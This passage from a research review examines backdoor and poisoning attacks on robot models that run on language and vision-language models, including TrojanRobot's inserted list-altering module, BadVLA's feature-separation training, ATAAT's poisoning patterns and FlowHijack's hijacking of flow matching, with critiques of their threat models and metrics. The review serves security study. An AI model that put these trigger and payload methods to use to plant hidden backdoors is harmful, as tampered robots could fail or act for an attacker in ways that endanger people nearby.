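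Xie and Wei-Kocsis also found that a backdoor trained into the plain-language stage, where the model states what the car should do, did not reliably survive the conversion into machine-readable commands, while one trained into the commands themselves did. This is a reason for caution about BALD's driving scores, which mostly stop at a written decision that may not always reach the motor. For coding agents, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) similarly backdoors reasoning models to target the structured calls that software executes. *BEAT* (2026) trains object triggers, much like BALD's scenes, into planners that take images directly.

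Better models could be easier or harder to attack through their demonstrations. Among the models Liu and colleagues tried, Gemini had the highest ASR, at 94.3%, but also the most false activations, at 19%. They suspected that it was better at learning from examples. Hu and colleagues also report that models that reason better are more susceptible to BadChain. But a stronger model may need fewer demonstrations, giving an attacker less to poison, and may flag a call that has no evident purpose. Repeating the ProgPrompt experiment with a current model would help to settle this. If the planner completed most of its tasks, the experiment would also properly measure how much the backdoor reduces task performance.

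## A malicious module inside the robot's pipeline, 2024 to 2025

The contextual backdoor needed both a poisoned prompt and a piece of the attacker's code on the robot. Three months later, in *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) described an attack that needs only the added component. They added an extra vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text, to a robot arm's pipeline and left the other models unchanged. They revised the paper in January 2025 and have since retitled it *Robot Collapse* (2024), keeping the original date. Both the attack and its results changed considerably between versions.

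### Why poisoned training data fits a modular robot badly

Wang and colleagues argued that poisoning the training data of the arm's vision model, as Gu and colleagues did with their sign detector, is poorly suited to attacking modular robots. They gave two reasons and added a third in the revision.

One reason is that the vision models differ too much for one backdoor method to work on all of them. One robot may use a detector that draws a box around the cup, while another uses a segmentation model that marks the cup's pixels. An attacker trains a backdoor for a particular kind of output, so a backdoor that shifts boxes won't work on a model that returns pixels.

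Many robots also send their camera images to a model that another company hosts, and the attacker can't reach that model's training data. This reason is weaker for open models, which an attacker can fine-tune and republish, as in BALD.

The third reason is that information passes between the modules. The planner sends the vision model a request specifying what to find, and the arm's movements depend on that request. Poisoning one model's training data gives an attacker no direct control over the request, which Wang and colleagues made their target.

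The revision calls the result a modular backdoor because it sits in an added module. It also calls it training-data-free because the attacker never touches the data used to train the robot's own models. The second term is slightly misleading for the first version of the attack, which involved training on the attacker's own photographs.

### A model between the planner and the vision model

Without an attack, the robot arm's planner receives an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate" and extracts a list of objects, V = [cup, plate]. The vision model takes this list and the camera image I and returns a position for each object. The arm then grips whatever is at the first position and releases it at the second.

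The attacker's model, Ω, intercepts the list on its way to the vision model:

V′ = Ω(V, I).

If the trigger object isn't in the image, V′ is the same as V and the arm carries out its task. If the trigger is there, V′ contains different objects, or the same ones in a different order. V′ keeps the same format as V, so the rest of the program runs without an error, and the vision model correctly locates the objects listed in V′.

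This works across different vision models because almost all of them take object names as text, even though their outputs differ. It also avoids much of the difficulty of hijacking a long sequence of movements. A backdoored VLA has to get more than a hundred steps right, but here the attacker changes only a word or two, and the robot's own vision model and controller locate the object and move the arm. However, the range of payloads is narrow. The module can redirect the arm to another object, but it can't make the arm move faster or grip harder.

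Wang and colleagues also defined a successful backdoor in such a robot. The tampered robot must depart from the correct actions in at most a share σ of cases without the trigger, and carry out the attacker's actions in at least a share γ of cases with it. They required σ to be small and γ to be large, but set no values. An attack that meets both conditions on many different robot systems counts as generally effective. The definition assumes that the robot worked before the tampering, but some of the systems they tested did not.

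### From a fine-tuned model to a prompted one

In the first version, Ω was a small open vision-language model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on fewer than 300 phone photographs. They photographed everyday scenes, then added a CD to each scene and photographed it again. For pictures without the CD, the correct answer was the original list. In *Robot Collapse*, the answer for pictures with the CD is the list with its last item moved to the front:

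[O₁, O₂, …, Oₖ] → [Oₖ, O₁, …, Oₖ₋₁].

Half of the training examples are poisoned, but the rate hardly matters because the attacker owns the model and nobody else will inspect its training data.

With new photographs and new object lists, the small model correctly left the list unchanged in 98% of clean cases, but it often missed the trigger and handled only 38% of triggered cases correctly. That figure fell to 32% with images from the camera on the test arm. The model recognised the trigger in roughly 40% of cases when the camera faced the objects almost straight on, and in none when the angle exceeded 60 degrees.

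The later version replaces the small model with a large general one, such as GPT-4o, and involves no training. A hidden system prompt describes the trigger object and how to alter the list when it appears. Wang and colleagues found that a loose description matched too many objects, so they narrowed it, for example from any CD to a yellow CD.

Changing the prompt changes the payload, and they tried three. With "put the cup on the plate", these would work as follows:

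- The permutation attack changes the order of the objects. The list becomes [plate, cup], and the arm tries to put the plate on the cup.
- The stagnation attack replaces every object with the same one. The list becomes [cup, cup], so the cup stays where it was.
- The intentional attack replaces the last object with one the attacker has chosen in advance, perhaps a napkin. The list becomes [cup, napkin], and the cup ends up on the napkin.

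An instruction such as "pick up the cup" names only one object, so there is nothing to swap or duplicate, and only the intentional attack works.

### Results on a real arm

Wang and colleagues first tested the fine-tuned model on a small desktop arm, running each of four instructions, such as moving rubbish to a bin, five times. The arm completed 90% of tasks without the CD in view. With the CD in view, the attack success rate (ASR) was 75%, ranging from 40% for picking up a wallet to 100% for moving rubbish and moving a chess piece.

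That version does much worse in the larger tests in *Robot Collapse*. These use a UR3e, a six-jointed arm made by Universal Robots, with GPT-4-turbo as the planner, 18 everyday instructions and four interchangeable vision models. Each score is the average of three runs. An attack counts as successful if the arm does what the attacker specified. The table gives averages in per cent, over the four vision models for the real arm and over four robot systems for the simulators.

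| Attack | ASR, real arm | Clean success, real arm | ASR, simulators | Clean success, simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59 | – | 82 |
| Fine-tuned module | 17 | 53 | 58 | 82 |
| Prompted, permutation | 35 | 50 | 86 | 86 |
| Prompted, stagnation | 56 | 59 | 86 | 83 |
| Prompted, intentional | 44 | 59 | 90 | 85 |

The fine-tuned module's ASR fell from 75% on four instructions to 17% on 18. The arm and the vision models also differed, so the number of instructions can't explain the whole drop, but a reader who knows only the 2024 figure will greatly overestimate this version.

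Results for the prompted attacks vary widely between vision models, which the averages don't show. In the table below, the second column gives the clean success rate of the untampered arm and the later columns give the ASR, all in per cent.

| Vision model | Clean success, no backdoor | Fine-tuned | Permutation | Stagnation | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 35 | 15 | 17 | 33 | 19 |
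| MiniGPT-v2 | 31 | 9 | 24 | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen-vl-max | 89 | 19 | 50 | 72 | 83 |
| Qwen-vl-max-latest | 80 | 24 | 48 | 74 | 76 |

The prompted attacks worked well on arms that performed their normal tasks well, because the attacker relies on the robot's own vision model to find the substituted object. In a test of the module alone, the intentional attack altered the list correctly every time, but the arm with MiniGPT-v2 never completed the attacker's task, presumably because the vision model couldn't find the object the attacker wanted. Robots are likely to get better at finding objects, which would make this attack more effective without extra work by the attacker.

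The stagnation results are weaker evidence that the backdoor worked, because an arm that fails to find the cup also leaves it where it was. With Qwen-vl-max, the untampered arm failed only 11% of the time, so at least 61 percentage points of the 72% stagnation rate probably come from the backdoor. With MiniGPT-v2, the untampered arm failed 69% of the time, so ordinary failure could account for the whole 43% stagnation rate. The main results include no runs of an untampered arm with the trigger object on the table, which would have shown how much of the stagnation was ordinary failure.

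Even without its trigger, the permutation attack lowered the success rate with Qwen-vl-max from 89% to 72%, although Wang and colleagues report no significant decline overall. The likely cause is that GPT-4o, as they note, sometimes mistook other blue objects, such as a bin or an umbrella, for the blue block used as the trigger. A user with a blue bin might therefore notice the backdoor fairly soon. The arm could also pick up the trigger block when told to stack a block.

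For the stagnation and intentional attacks, the clean scores are identical to those of the untampered arm with all four vision models, including the spread across the three runs. Separate physical trials would be very unlikely to match so exactly. Wang and colleagues may have reused the original runs, reasoning that a module that leaves the list unchanged can't affect the arm. That reasoning is fair, but if they did reuse the runs, these scores are not independent evidence that the backdoor is harmless when idle.

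### Results in simulation

The simulator tests cover Code as Policies, VoxPoser, ProgPrompt and Visual Programming. According to an appendix to *Robot Collapse*, these set-ups had no vision module to mislead, so the backdoor sat between the planner and the actions. This probably explains much of the gap between the scores of 86% to 90% in simulation and 35% to 56% on the real arm. If the program already has every object's position, an altered list leads almost directly to an altered movement. The simulator scores show that a large model follows its hidden instructions reliably, but they are weak evidence of how well the attack works with a camera and a cluttered table.

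Wang and colleagues compare these scores with an average of 85% for the contextual backdoor and conclude that their own attack is better, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence for this. The contextual backdoor's figures match those Liu and colleagues published, to within rounding, and its row is the only one without error margins, so the figures appear to come from the earlier paper. Without a backdoor, ProgPrompt completed more than 80% of its tasks in Wang and colleagues' tests and 18% in the earlier ones, so the two groups probably scored it differently as well.

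*Robot Collapse* also lists the contextual backdoor among attacks confined to simulators, but Liu and colleagues ran it on two real vehicles. The claim to novelty is stronger for robot arms.

### An attacker who can add but not change

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot modify or replace any of the robot's components, including the language model, the vision model, the function libraries and the program that runs the arm. The attacker can, however, build an outside model and add it to the system.

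It is hard to see how both can be true. In a working robot, the planner's list goes straight to the vision model. To put another model between them, someone has to edit the code that connects them. The assumption makes sense only if that code doesn't count as a component, yet on most robots it is the part an intruder would most want access to.

The main objection to TrojanRobot, as to the contextual backdoor's function, is that it is an ordinary software compromise with a neural network added. An attacker who can reroute messages inside a robot could write a few lines of code that use any object detector to check for a CD and then swap two names. Security engineers have dealt with this kind of malicious code for decades, and it does not depend on how robot models learn.

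Wang and colleagues argue in *Robot Collapse* that people who use robots often outsource the building of the robots' policies to a service provider, which chooses the models, connects them and delivers a finished system. A malicious provider could include the extra module without breaking into anything, and the customer would test the robot by using it.

The answer explains how the module could get there, but it also makes the attacker much stronger than the threat model suggests. A provider that assembles the whole robot can change any part of it, so leaving the original models alone is a restriction the researchers chose rather than one the attacker faces. The experiments show how little a dishonest provider has to add, but not what an outsider could do.

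*Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives a better reason to use a learned module instead of a few lines of code. It concedes that a rule-based attack could achieve similar objectives, but argues that a code audit would find it more easily because its malicious logic is explicit. A network's weights contain no line that names a trigger object such as a CD. In the paper, the attacker uses a compromised supplier or a malicious update to add a small network beside the controller of a wheeled robot that checks stock in a shop. The added network looks like a harmless auxiliary part and takes effect only in particular geometric situations. The attacker does not alter the main controller's weights or its training data.

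This argument fits the fine-tuned version of TrojanRobot, which was the weaker one on the real arm. The stronger, prompted version's instructions name the trigger and payload in plain language, so anyone who found the prompt would understand it at once, perhaps faster than they would understand code. The prompt would stay hidden only if the provider kept it on its own server. Even then, an auditor could ask why the robot sends every request through a second vision-language model.

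### Whether it counts as a backdoor

The robot as a whole fits the usual definition of a backdoored system, but none of its original models has a backdoor. Inspecting the planner and the vision model would therefore turn up no fault, but comparing the list that leaves the planner with the list that reaches the vision model would reveal the tampering on the first triggered run. The dispute isn't only about words, because choosing the right check depends on knowing that the fault lies between the models.

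Reviews of the field classify supply-chain attacks differently. Huang and colleagues count them as one of three types of backdoor in robots that run on language models, and include attacks on vision-language models, LoRA adapters and software toolkits. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, sorts attacks by where the risk enters the system. It places BadVLA, which tampers with a VLA's weights, under the model itself, and a tampered package for the robot's software under the surrounding supply chain. By that rule, an inserted module would also fall under the supply chain.

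In TrojanRobot, the model that located objects for the robot arm was clean, and the backdoor was in a separate model placed in front of it. An earlier review of humanoid robots, also called *SoK* (2025), almost certainly refers to this attack when it describes a backdoor embedded in the pretrained vision-language model controlling a UR3e arm. The review makes a small but important error about which model contained the backdoor.

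### Later attacks on the pipeline

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 address the weakness in TrojanRobot's threat model by hiding the backdoor in a component that the victim chooses to install.

*MuTRAP* (2025) attacks robots that send their tasks to a shared language model on a central server. General models often lack knowledge of a particular workplace, so each robot puts a soft prompt, a block of trained numbers, in front of its request to adapt the model to the job. The attacker can't tamper with the central model or the robot's hardware, but hides a backdoor in the soft prompt while training it. The robot then plans normally until a trigger phrase appears in the input. An attacker limited to the soft prompt is believable, because the robot has to get one from somewhere.

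Xie and Wei-Kocsis do something similar with LoRA. In their threat model, an engineer downloads a set of poisoned LoRA weights, called an adapter, and loads it into the language model that commands the robot. The attacker has no control over the prompts, the messages between modules or ROS 2, the widely used software that carries those messages, and all of these are assumed to work as designed. TrojanRobot instead assumes that the models are sound and that the attacker has tampered with the connections between modules.

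*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) lends some support to the objection that this is ordinary software compromise. The paper catalogues threats to robots that run on language models. One entry, malicious tool substitution, describes a tampered skill that the robot finds under a trusted name and runs. The paper classifies it under existing supply-chain attack codes in two standard security lists, OWASP and ATT&CK. For this kind of attack, at least, robot makers can start from methods that software companies already use.

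Two papers from 2026 study attacks on an earlier stage, the pipeline that trains a robot. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* concerns world models, which learn to predict what happens after each action and can then supply practice for a robot. The attacker sells or donates recordings of people steering robots. The recordings look safe enough to pass a check of the dataset, but they contain subtle changes that affect the world model and, through it, the robot. The attacker can't add openly unsafe sequences or choose the prompts and rewards that the developer will use later, but is assumed to know the inner workings of the models, an assumption the paper describes as strong.

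The attack in *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) needs much less access. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on a public platform for 3D objects, with no access to the robot, its models or its software. Developers who train robots in simulation download objects from these platforms, and each object includes a collision mesh, the shape that the simulator uses to calculate contact. The attacker uploads an object with a false mesh, and the robot practises grasping that shape. The developer tests the robot on the same mesh before moving it to real hardware, so the test can't expose the error. This attack is closer to data poisoning than to a backdoor.

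## Backdoors optimised into a robot model's internal features, 2025 to 2026

TrojanRobot changed the messages between the models in the arm's pipeline and left the models themselves unchanged. A VLA is a single network with no such messages, so an attacker has to change the network itself. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) present *BadVLA* as the first backdoor attack on VLAs.

The attacker in *BadVLA* is a provider that trains the model for a customer, like the malicious trainer in the early work on road signs. It knows the model's starting weights and controls the training, but it can't alter the architecture or touch the robot after delivery. Unlike the attackers in the earlier sections, it never specifies a wrong movement.

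### Moving the features, then training on clean data

A VLA converts an image into features, lists of numbers that later layers use to choose a movement. Zhou and colleagues divided the model into a perception module, which produces the features, and the backbone and action modules, which use them. In OpenVLA, they planted the backdoor in the projector, the small network that converts image features into a form the language model can use.

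In stage one, they keep a copy of the original model as a fixed reference and train the perception module to minimise

mean ‖f_θ(x) − f_ref(x)‖² − λ · mean ‖f_θ(x′) − f_θ(x)‖².

Here x is a clean input and x′ is the same input with the trigger added. The features of the model in training are f_θ, those of the reference are f_ref, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The reference term penalises drift in the features of clean images. The separation term has a minus sign, so minimising the total moves the features of triggered images away from those of clean ones.

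In the example of the arm with the cup and the plate, the scene's features should stay roughly where they were. If someone puts a red mug on the table, the features should end up far away, although the picture has hardly changed. The formula doesn't specify an action or where the triggered features should go.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Before stage one, the similarity between the clean and triggered versions of an image was 0.98, so the original model hardly reacted to the trigger. Afterwards it was 0.21, which means the altered model represents the two images as almost unrelated.

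In stage two, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains everything else on clean demonstrations with the usual imitation objective. The backbone and action modules learn to turn the features of ordinary images into good movements, but don't receive the features of any triggered image during this stage.

The robot fails because, when the mug appears, the perception module produces features unlike any the rest of the network was trained on. A network gives an output for every input, so the arm still receives a movement command at each step. But no training example linked those features to a sensible movement, so nothing guides the gripper to the cup.

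The general backdoor objective in the first section had a triggered term with a′, the action the attacker wants. BadVLA has no a′, so it needs no false demonstrations. Someone who watched every recording in the stage-two dataset would find nothing wrong, and stage two by itself is ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence of the backdoor is in the stage-one objective, which the customer never sees, and in the finished model's features.

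The paper's formal definition also includes a search for the best trigger, with a limit on how much the trigger may change the image. However, the published algorithm updates only the model's weights, optimising how the model represents a fixed trigger. The experiments used a plain block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick as triggers.

### The payload is failure

The attacker can choose when the arm fails, but not what it does instead. For example, a provider could make the arm fail at the cup task whenever a red mug is on the table, but couldn't make it carry the cup to the bin. Zhou and colleagues list "targeted attack design" among their contributions, but in their conclusion they call the attack untargeted and leave targeted backdoors to future work.

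In the recorded paths, a triggered arm starts out much as usual, then drifts off course over many steps until it misses its grasp. When the task was to put a tin of alphabet soup in a basket, the arm made detours and irregular movements. Zhou and colleagues consider this gradual drift stealthier than a sudden jerk. An operator would at first see only a clumsy robot, but the arm would fail every time the mug was there, and the operator might well suspect the mug.

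### Results on OpenVLA and SpatialVLA

The main tests used four versions of OpenVLA, one for each LIBERO suite. The table gives percentages averaged over the four suites, before and after the attack.

| Trigger | Success without trigger, before → after | Success with trigger, before → after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 97.1 → 95.9 | 97.1 → 0 | 98.3 |
| Red mug | 97.5 → 96.7 | 95.0 → 1.3 | 97.8 |
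| Red stick | 96.7 → 95.0 | 95.9 → 1.3 | 96.1 |

Unlike TrojanRobot's main tests, these results include a control in which an untampered model runs with the trigger in view. That model still completed at least 95% of tasks, so the mug and the stick hardly disturb a normal robot, and the backdoor accounts for nearly all the failures. The scores for single suites are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 runs each. If so, a drop in clean success of 1.7 percentage points is one run, and most of the drops are one or two runs.

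The "before" scores are surprisingly high for OpenVLA. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists published averages on the same four suites of 76.5% for the original OpenVLA and 97.1% for its successor, which has continuous outputs. Zhou and colleagues therefore probably used the successor or something close to it. This matters when comparing attacks, because later papers describe BadVLA as an attack on models that output tokens.

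The attack also worked on SpatialVLA in SimplerEnv, another simulator. With the trigger present, the backdoored model failed every run of three tasks, including picking up a drinks can. An untampered SpatialVLA succeeded in 70% of runs with the same trigger. The scores are all multiples of 10%, so each is probably based on ten runs.

Zhou and colleagues varied the size of the trigger from 1% to 10% of the image. The smallest trigger gave a moderately lower ASR, and moving the trigger between the centre and two corners made little difference. They report that the backdoor also survived image compression, added noise and further fine-tuning. The experiments were all in simulation and covered only OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, although the conclusion also mentions RT-2, a robot model from Google.

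### What the ASR of 98% measures

BadVLA's attack success rate is not the share of triggered runs that failed. The formula is

ASR = min(1, (1 − S_trig / B_trig) · (S_clean / B_clean)),

where S is the success rate of the backdoored model and B that of the untampered one, with or without the trigger. The first factor measures how far the trigger lowers success. The other measures how much ordinary skill the backdoored model has kept, and the cap stops the score from exceeding 100%.

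On LIBERO-10 with the pixel block, the backdoored model completed 95.0% of clean tasks and none with the trigger, while the untampered model completed 96.7% of clean tasks. The first factor is 1 − 0/96.7 = 1 and the second is 95.0/96.7 = 0.982, so their product, the ASR, is 98.2%. The ASR is below 100% because the backdoored model did slightly worse on clean tasks, not because any triggered runs succeeded.

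The same calculation can overstate an attack's success. With the mug as the trigger on LIBERO-Object, the arm completed 5% of triggered tasks, against 95% for an untampered model, so the first factor is 94.7%. Without the trigger, the backdoored model happened to do slightly better than the original, which raised the ASR to 96.4%. On SpatialVLA's drinks-can task, every triggered run failed, but the ASR was only 87.5% because clean success was 70% instead of 80%, a difference of one run if there were ten.

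There is still a case for the formula, because it gives a robot that can't do anything a score of zero, while the simplest untargeted definition would give it 100%.

### Taking the attack apart

To see what each part contributes, Zhou and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and repeated the tests with the pixel block. The averages over the four suites, in per cent, were as follows.

| Version | Clean success | ASR |
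|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 95.9 | 98.8 |
| Without the separation term | 92.1 | 1.2 |
| Without the reference term | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Without stage two | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the separation term, there is no backdoor, and the model works and ignores the trigger as it did before tampering. The feature separation therefore makes the arm fail, which stage two does not do alone.

The row without the reference term shows a lower ASR, even though the trigger was no less reliable. In each suite, the ASR equals clean success after the attack divided by clean success before it. On LIBERO-10, 38.3/95.0 gives the reported 40.3%, which is possible only if the arm failed every triggered run. The reference term preserves performance without the trigger, especially on long tasks. Without the term, clean success was 93.3% on LIBERO-Object but only 38.3% on LIBERO-10.

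Without stage two, the robot fails at every task, with or without the trigger. The reference term evidently doesn't keep the clean features close enough to the originals for the untouched backbone to use them. Stage two has to train the rest of the network to use the shifted features, which also fits the network more tightly to clean images.

The full attack scores 98.8% here and 98.3% in the main results, although its clean success rates are the same in both. The scores differ because the comparison model completed 95.0% of LIBERO-10 tasks in one table and 96.7% in the other.

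### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

BadVLA requires the attacker to control training, because the attack splits training into stages. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needs less control and makes the robot perform an action the attacker chose. The paper proposes an attack, although its full title refers to a framework "against backdoor attacks".

It starts from a claim about why simpler methods fail on VLAs. At each training step, an example produces a gradient, which gives the change in the weights that would best improve the model on that example. Chen and colleagues compared the gradient from clean examples, g_c, with the gradient from poisoned ones, g_p, using cosine similarity again:

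Sim = (g_c · g_p) / (‖g_c‖ ‖g_p‖).

The similarity stayed near 0 under the paper's own method but settled at about −0.4 for a version of BadVLA adapted to ordinary training. The paper's term for negative similarity is gradient interference.

A small calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose 5% of the examples are poisoned and both gradients have length 1. A joint step is then 0.95 g_c + 0.05 g_p. At a similarity of −0.4, the step moves 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.4 = −0.33 along the poisoned gradient, so it makes the model worse at the backdoor. At a similarity of 0, the step moves 0.05 along the poisoned gradient, so the model learns the backdoor slowly but steadily.

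The first section of this report argued that clean and triggered objectives hardly conflict, since a trained model can satisfy both at once. Chen and colleagues' measurements show that the objectives can still conflict during training. At the start, the model represents the cup scene almost identically with and without the trigger, so a training step that improves one movement tends to worsen the other. Huang and colleagues also observed conflicting gradients in a preliminary analysis for *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*.

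An attack could still stall early in training and recover later when the poisoned and clean gradients conflict, because the clean gradient shrinks as the model masters its task. In the calculation above, the poisoned gradient outweighs the clean one once it is about eight times as long.

### ATAAT's two ways round the conflict

ATAAT has a version for attackers who can only contribute data. They add a visible trigger and a faint pattern of pixel changes to some training images, then pair those images with the action they want. They can't access the victim's model, so they compute the pattern on a public image model. The computation rewards features that match the target and penalises any overlap, positive or negative, between the poisoned and clean gradients. If the pattern carries over to the victim's model, that model learns the backdoor during ordinary training without interference.

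The attacker uses the faint pattern only during training. Once the robot is in use, the attacker needs only the visible object, which is a yellow sticky note by default. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker alters one to three recordings per LIBERO task.

The other version is for attackers who can edit the weights, for example before publishing a fine-tuned model. They run the model on ordinary tasks, find the neurons that hardly respond, and train only those on triggered examples. The clean and poisoned gradients then don't conflict, because they act on different weights. In OpenVLA, these neurons accounted for about 1.8% of the adjustable parameters.

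Chen and colleagues tested both versions on OpenVLA. The table compares them with BadVLA, which the team adapted to each setting. All figures are percentages. Targeted success is the attack success rate for the attacker's chosen action.

| Setting and suite | ATAAT clean success | ATAAT targeted success | Adapted BadVLA clean success | Adapted BadVLA targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only, LIBERO-Object | 90.1 | 85.9 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
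| Data only, LIBERO-Spatial | 88.8 | 83.5 | 17.5 | 13.1 |
| Weights, LIBERO-Object | 79.3 | 74.8 | 50.8 | 37.7 |
| Weights, LIBERO-Spatial | 78.1 | 72.5 | 52.1 | 39.2 |

On LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks, the data-only version reached 84.7%. If these figures hold up, an outsider with a few recordings can do something that BadVLA's attacker, who has full control over training, did not attempt.

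Oddly, the attacker with more access does worse. The backdoored model's clean success rate on LIBERO-Spatial was 78.1%, compared with 91.5% for an untampered model, although Chen and colleagues say that freezing the other parameters perfectly preserves the model's existing skills. Neurons that respond weakly to ordinary images must either still contribute to ordinary movements or start to interfere with them once strengthened by training.

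### How much the ATAAT comparison proves

The comparison with BadVLA is weaker than it appears in the table. BadVLA has no target action, so its targeted score depends on how Chen and colleagues adapted it. Its two stages also serve no purpose for an attacker who can't control training. The paper's figures for BadVLA vary widely too. In another test, on picking up a red cup, the adapted BadVLA scored 93.2% and ATAAT scored 94.5%.

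The explanation for the failed baselines is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues say that clean gradients drown out the backdoor. If so, a poisoned model should ignore the trigger but keep its ordinary skill. Instead, a simple poisoning attack modelled on *BadNets* left OpenVLA with a clean success rate of 4.5% on LIBERO-Spatial.

Another experiment in the paper gives the expected result. When Chen and colleagues removed the faint pattern from their own method, leaving a visible trigger and a target action, targeted success on LIBERO-10 fell from 84.7% to 3.2%, while clean success stayed at 88.1%. Without the pattern, their method is very close to the simple attack that supposedly ruined the model. The two tests used different suites, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 points in clean success, so the baseline set-up was probably faulty. Chen and colleagues cite the baselines'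 high training loss as evidence against a faulty implementation, but a faulty implementation would also produce a high loss.

The removal test remains the best evidence for the faint pattern, because it changed nothing else. The pattern without the visible trigger gave only 0.5%.

A data-only attacker also has to guess what kind of vision system the victim uses. On LIBERO-Spatial, targeted success was 83.5% when the attacker computed the pattern on CLIP and 81.4% on SigLIP, both public models trained on images paired with text. It fell to 22.7% and 14.2% on two models trained only to recognise images. The guess is easy when robot models use similar vision systems, and a less common design would make it harder.

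The backdoor depends on both the instruction and the trigger object. When the trigger, a red cup, was in view but the instruction was an unrelated one to pick up a black bowl, the arm completed 92.1% of tasks, compared with 95.3% without the cup. Rewording the instruction would not protect a user, because targeted success on LIBERO-Spatial fell only from 83.5% to 81.2% with synonyms and to 79.4% with restructured sentences.

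Chen and colleagues define targeted success only briefly, and their formulas use a single target action, so it is hard to tell how long a sequence the arm had to complete. Completing a long sequence is the difficult part of a targeted attack. They also include pictures of a real arm reacting to a water bottle, a pointing hand, an open drawer and a person's watch. They give no trial counts for these pictures, which show that such triggers can work, but not how often.

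### How flow matching produces a movement

OpenVLA picks each number in a movement from 256 bins. Many newer robot models instead use flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually shifts them until they form a movement. The best-known open example is π0, which produces a short sequence of movements at a time. The network gives the direction and speed of the shift at every moment, and these directions and speeds make up a vector field.

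In training, the correct movement A is known. Engineers draw random noise ε and mix the two:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, ε, and at τ = 1 it is the correct movement, A. The straight path between them has the constant velocity A − ε, and the network learns to predict this velocity from the camera image, the instruction, the current mixture and τ. When the robot is working, A is unknown, so the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity from τ = 0 to τ = 1.

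In an example with a single number, the gripper should move 3 cm to the right and the noise is −1, so the velocity is 4. The value is 1 halfway through and 3 at the end.

### FlowHijack bends the start of the path

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026), published at the computer-vision conference CVPR, presented the first backdoor aimed at this process. The attacker fine-tunes an open model such as π0 and releases it as an improved version. In the main tests, the attacker poisoned five of the 50 recordings for each task, a rate of 10%.

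For triggered images, the attack trains the network to predict the velocity towards a malicious movement A*, but only during the early part of the path:

L_hijack = mean ‖v_θ(A_τ, o′, τ) − (A* − ε)‖², for τ between 0 and τ₀.

Here v_θ is the predicted velocity, o′ is the observation with the trigger, and τ₀ marks the end of the early part. A_τ is now a mixture of noise and A*. The usual loss on clean data preserves the model's ordinary skill.

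There are two payloads. Pose-locking sets A* to a fixed pose, so the arm goes there and stays. The offset payload, called initial perturbation in the paper, adds a small constant shift to the correct movement. In the cup task, the gripper would move towards the cup normally but close slightly to one side of it.

A further term handles appearances. It penalises any difference between the length of the velocity with the trigger and its length without it:

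L_mimic = mean | ‖v_θ(A_τ, o′)‖ − ‖v_θ(A_τ, o)‖ |.

The backdoor can change the direction of the arm's movement but should keep its speed normal, because An and colleagues had noticed that crude backdoors made the arm move in ways that a simple speed limit would catch. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with BadVLA. They scored failed runs with penalties for overloaded joints, excessive speed and collisions. Failures triggered by BadVLA averaged 150.7, compared with 15.2 when a robot failed a task normally.

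An and colleagues say that an early error ruins the whole movement because following the path amplifies it. The arithmetic of flow matching gives some reason to doubt that. In the example above, suppose the attacker wants 5 instead of 3. The hijacked velocity is 6, so the value halfway is 2. A well-trained clean field would then move the value from 2 at a velocity of 2 and still reach the correct value of 3.

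The attack must therefore rely on something else. The later velocities may change too, since the same weights produce them. Or, as the paper's appendix also suggests, the early part may determine the overall course, such as which object to approach, while the later part only refines it. The experiments fit either explanation. The ASR was 24% with the shortest early part that An and colleagues tried, and it reached 100% when they lengthened that part enough.

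### Upturned cups and potted plants

An and colleagues preferred triggers that belong in the scene, because BadVLA's white block would look strange on a kitchen counter. Their triggers include object states, such as an upturned cup or an open drawer, and background details, such as a potted plant or a person wearing a watch.

They rejected written triggers because the wording of instructions seemed to have little effect on π0. It opened the drawer as usual when they added "with cup" to the instruction, and it still moved the bowl when they deleted the word "bowl" from "put the bowl on the plate". These tests are limited evidence because they used a model without a backdoor. The model in *BadVLA* also did not respond to the triggers until training made it sensitive to them. Li and colleagues had already built a backdoor that used a trigger word together with a purple ball.

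The table gives the ASR on π0 in per cent. An and colleagues define it as the share of triggered tasks that fail.

| Trigger | Attack | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White block | Adapted BadVLA | 95.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| White block | Pose-locking | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 88.9 |
| White block | Offset | 86.7 | 93.1 | 95.5 | 91.1 |
| Object state | Adapted BadVLA | 62.2 | 11.2 | 68.9 | 13.4 |
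| Object state | Pose-locking | 57.8 | 100 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Object state | Offset | 64.4 | 100 | 73.1 | 91.1 |
| Background | Adapted BadVLA | 67.1 | 11.7 | 71.1 | 15.3 |
| Background | Pose-locking | 88.9 | 97.8 | 68.9 | 100 |
| Background | Offset | 88.9 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 |

FlowHijack preserved the model's normal performance well. With the offset payload and either of the two natural kinds of trigger, the success rate on clean inputs stayed within 3.4 points of the untampered π0's in every suite. On LIBERO-Goal with the object-state trigger, it was 2 points higher.

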